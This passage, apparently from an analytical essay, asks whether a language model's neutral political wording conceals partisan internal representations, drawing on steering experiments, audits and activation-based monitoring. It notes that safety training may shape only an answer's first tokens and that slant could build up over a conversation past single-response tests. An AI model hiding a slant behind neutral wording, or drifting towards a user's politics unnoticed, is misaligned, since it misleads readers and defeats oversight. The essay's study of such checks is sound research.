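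If this is right, the argument about concealment may apply too broadly, because every neutral-sounding text would hide some slant, even a careful encyclopedia entry written by a person. Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree, which *Embracing Contradiction* also describes, is more useful here. OpenAI seems to have found the same in practice, since even the reference answers it wrote to illustrate objectivity don't get a perfect score. If neutrality is a matter of degree, we can answer whether a model's text is more slanted than a conscientious person's text on the same subject.

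A chatbot can also avoid concealment without being perfectly neutral, by being transparent about its output, which *Embracing Contradiction* lists as one of its approximations. For example, the chatbot could give a one-sided answer and say that it is one-sided.

### Three senses of "conceal"

In the weakest sense of "conceal", to conceal something is to leave it unsaid. The interpreter conceals her opinion of the slur from the court in this sense, along with nearly everything else she knows. A model that writes "estate tax" without mentioning who says "death tax" also conceals information it has learned, and there is nothing wrong with that.

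The word can also refer to an unused capacity. The aligned Llama model can write partisan text, as the steering experiments showed, but it seldom does so on its own. The mask in Tam's *The Neutral Mask* is mostly of this kind. She calls the model's neutrality functional, because it lies in what the model writes, and contrasts it with structural neutrality, which would require the partisan structure to be gone. An unused capacity is no more deceptive than a speechwriter writing a balanced encyclopedia entry, but it is a reason to ask what might trigger it.

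In a stronger sense, to conceal is to mislead the reader, and this sense gives the argument's conclusion its force as an accusation. Neutral wording misleads readers if it makes them trust that the facts were fairly selected when they weren't. This can happen without anyone intending it, just as a fuel gauge stuck on "full" misleads drivers. The accusation holds only if premise 4 is true, or at least the part about slanted selection and emphasis.

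Text can mislead even if the other premises are false, though. A model with no leanings could summarise a lopsided set of search results in neutral words and leave readers with a lopsided view. Harmful concealment and loaded internals can therefore each occur without the other. The argument seems stronger than it is because the evidence supports the weaker senses of "conceal", while the strongest sense is the one that causes alarm.

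### Do neutral writers need loaded internals?

There is a good case that neutral wording does conceal loaded internals. Anthropic wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible. A model that met the strict standard of neutral representation couldn't do this, because it couldn't tell the two kinds apart. The experiments on race fit this view: restoring the racial sense of "black" and "white" made a Llama model's pairings less biased.

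A model can represent connotation without favouring one side, so the need to represent it doesn't justify failing the loose standard.

The argument against relying on this kind of neutrality is that it depends on habits of output, which can break. Tam calls Llama's neutrality both real and fragile, and cites research that found safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If political balance works the same way, a model that got past a balanced opening might continue with a partisan answer. Her steering experiments changed the aligned model's stance by altering its activations, which users can't do. The Princeton audit found only a small effect, but it is more worrying in this respect because the effect required only a setting that people use every day.

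Fragility is a good reason to test neutrality under more conditions. Anthropic acknowledges that its 2025 test graded only one response to one short prompt at a time, which would miss any slant that builds up over a conversation. But fragility gives developers little reason to remove a model's partisan knowledge. A court makes sure its interpreter is reliable by checking her translations, especially in cases where she might have a stake, rather than by hiring someone who has never heard a slur. Tam comes close to this view when she writes that developers should target a model's tendency to use its partisan knowledge. But she also raises the possibility of methods that would align the representations themselves, without saying how the model could then still recognise a loaded phrase.

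Activations could still help with the checking. If partisan readings from a model's activations drifted towards the user's politics over a long conversation, developers might notice before any single answer looked slanted. They would first have to show that the direction used for these readings represents the same thing at the end of the conversation as at the start, and Lampinen's experiments are a reason to doubt that it does.
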